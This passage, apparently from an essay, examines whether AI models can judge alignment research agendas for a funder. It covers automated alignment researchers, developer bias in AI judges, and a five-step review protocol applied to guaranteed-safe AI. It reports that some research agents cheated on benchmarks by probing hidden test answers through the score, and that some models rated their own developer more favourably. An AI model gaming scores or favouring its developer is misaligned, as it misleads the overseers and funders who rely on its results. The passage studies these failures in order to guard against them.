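- Public benchmarks already measure many of these failures.
- Progress depends on scarce human time.
- The work is comparatively safe to automate, because a benchmark decides whether a fix works, so flawed human judgement can't let an error through.

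The agents' leading methods improved results on an unseen benchmark for all ten failures. They also outperformed the best human proposals for the seven failures that people worked on, although the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another version of the paper with a narrower title, cautions that the findings may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

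These results are impressive, but they are weak evidence that a model can judge an alignment agenda. Chen and colleagues deliberately left out problems such as how to supervise AI on tasks people can't check, and a funder would most need help with agendas on those problems. Even with clear scores, the agents sometimes cheated. In April, some worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. In August, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, though none of the methods the team reported came from those attempts. An AI judge could write a persuasive but unsound assessment of a conceptual agenda, and no score would expose it.

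The agents also followed the dominant literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique. An AI judge with this habit would tend to underrate unusual agendas with few papers. It might also prefer agendas with good benchmarks to equally important ones without them. Anthropic notes that some failures may be too rare or too new for anyone to have built a benchmark for them.

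### When the judge has an interest in the verdict

An assistant built on Claude may have to assess a method for detecting deception in Claude, a critic's attack on Anthropic's safety policy, or an agenda that OpenAI favours. We would expect a human reviewer in this position to declare a conflict of interest. A model could be biased without anything like loyalty to its developer, for example because it was trained on far more arguments from the developer than from the developer's critics.

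No published study appears to have measured whether models favour their developer's alignment research, or whether they are unfair to research on themselves. The nearest evidence is about the companies rather than their research. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compared how models treated stories about their own developer and stories about other AI companies, on a scale where zero means no partiality. Grok 4.20 scored 0.183 in its developer's favour, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.133, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.037 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.031. Llama 4 Maverick's 0.017 was too small to distinguish from zero. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 0.048, well below V3.2, so a result for one model doesn't carry over to the next from the same company.

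*Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years, and varied which company the user was thinking of investing in. All three Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. Two GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability about 1.2% higher when the company was Google. Telling every model to be harder on its own developer would therefore make some of them less fair.

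A developer could test for the same bias in judgements of research by taking unpublished proposals, which models can't recognise, attributing each one to different companies, and asking models from several developers to score them. Suppose a model gives a proposal 7 out of 10 under its own developer's name and 6 under a rival's, while models from other companies give it 6.5 and 6.3. The gap is 1 point for the first model and 0.2 for the others, so about 0.8 of a point looks like partiality, and the rest may reflect the developer's reputation.

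Until someone runs such a test, a funder can remove company names and compare the verdicts of models from different developers. But models will recognise well-known agendas without the names, and comparing verdicts will help less on questions where all the large developers share an interest, such as whether to fund research that argues for building less powerful AI. For those questions, the funder needs a human judge from outside the industry.

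### A protocol, applied to guaranteed-safe AI

Suppose the foundation asks about guaranteed-safe AI, the agenda that Gleave doubted. Its researchers want AI to produce code or plans with a quantitative guarantee that the output meets a formal definition of safety, given a formal model of the world. One version would put a "gatekeeper" between people and a dangerous AI and let only provably safe actions through. The assistant could proceed in five steps.

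1. Sort the agenda's claims by how anyone could check them. A computer can check a proof that a program meets its specification, and experiments can show how often AI produces such programs. But the proof is no protection if the specification leaves out a kind of harm or the model of the world is wrong. Whether people can get both right for a powerful AI is largely a conceptual question.

2. Collect critiques from more than one list, and open every item. The Shallow Review lists four, by Zvi Mowshowitz, Gleave, Dickson and Greenblatt. A defender's post, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, names the two most substantive that its author knew of, Andrew Dickson's essay on the limits of formal verification and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds. The lists share only Dickson's, which is a clear sign that the assistant should keep searching.

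3. Follow each objection through the replies, including the comments. The defender's post isn't in the Shallow Review's entry. In a later exchange of comments, a critic remained frustrated with advocacy for the approach, describing it as suited to closed, well-understood domains. A supporter agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet, but pointed out that the agenda's main paper was less than a year old and that several funded projects would serve as tests.

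4. Record the standing of each objection, and what could have changed since.

| Objection | Standing | What to check now |
|---|---|---|
| The approach suits only closed, well-understood domains | Disputed | Whether anyone has made it work in a more open setting |
| There are no compelling demonstrations | Conceded, with a request for more time | What the funded projects have produced |
| The ambitious versions may not be tractable | Opinion without reasons | Whether Gleave has explained his doubts since |

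5. Check the judge. The foundation runs the assessment on models from at least two developers, then shows the draft to a supporter and a critic. A gatekeeper would restrict the systems that every large AI company sells, so at least one reader should have no ties to any of them.

The second row of the table matters most in late 2026. "Less than a year old" was a fair defence when the supporter wrote it, but it has since expired. Before checking the newer results, the assistant might draft this:

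Guaranteed-safe AI could give strong assurances wherever people can specify what counts as safe and how the relevant part of the world works. Supporters and critics disagree about how far this extends beyond closed, well-understood domains. Early on, a supporter conceded that there were no compelling demonstrations and asked for time. We recommend funding a trial in one named domain, with an independent group checking the specification, and postponing any larger grant until we see what the earlier projects achieved.

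If those projects have already reported, the assistant should replace the last clause with their results.
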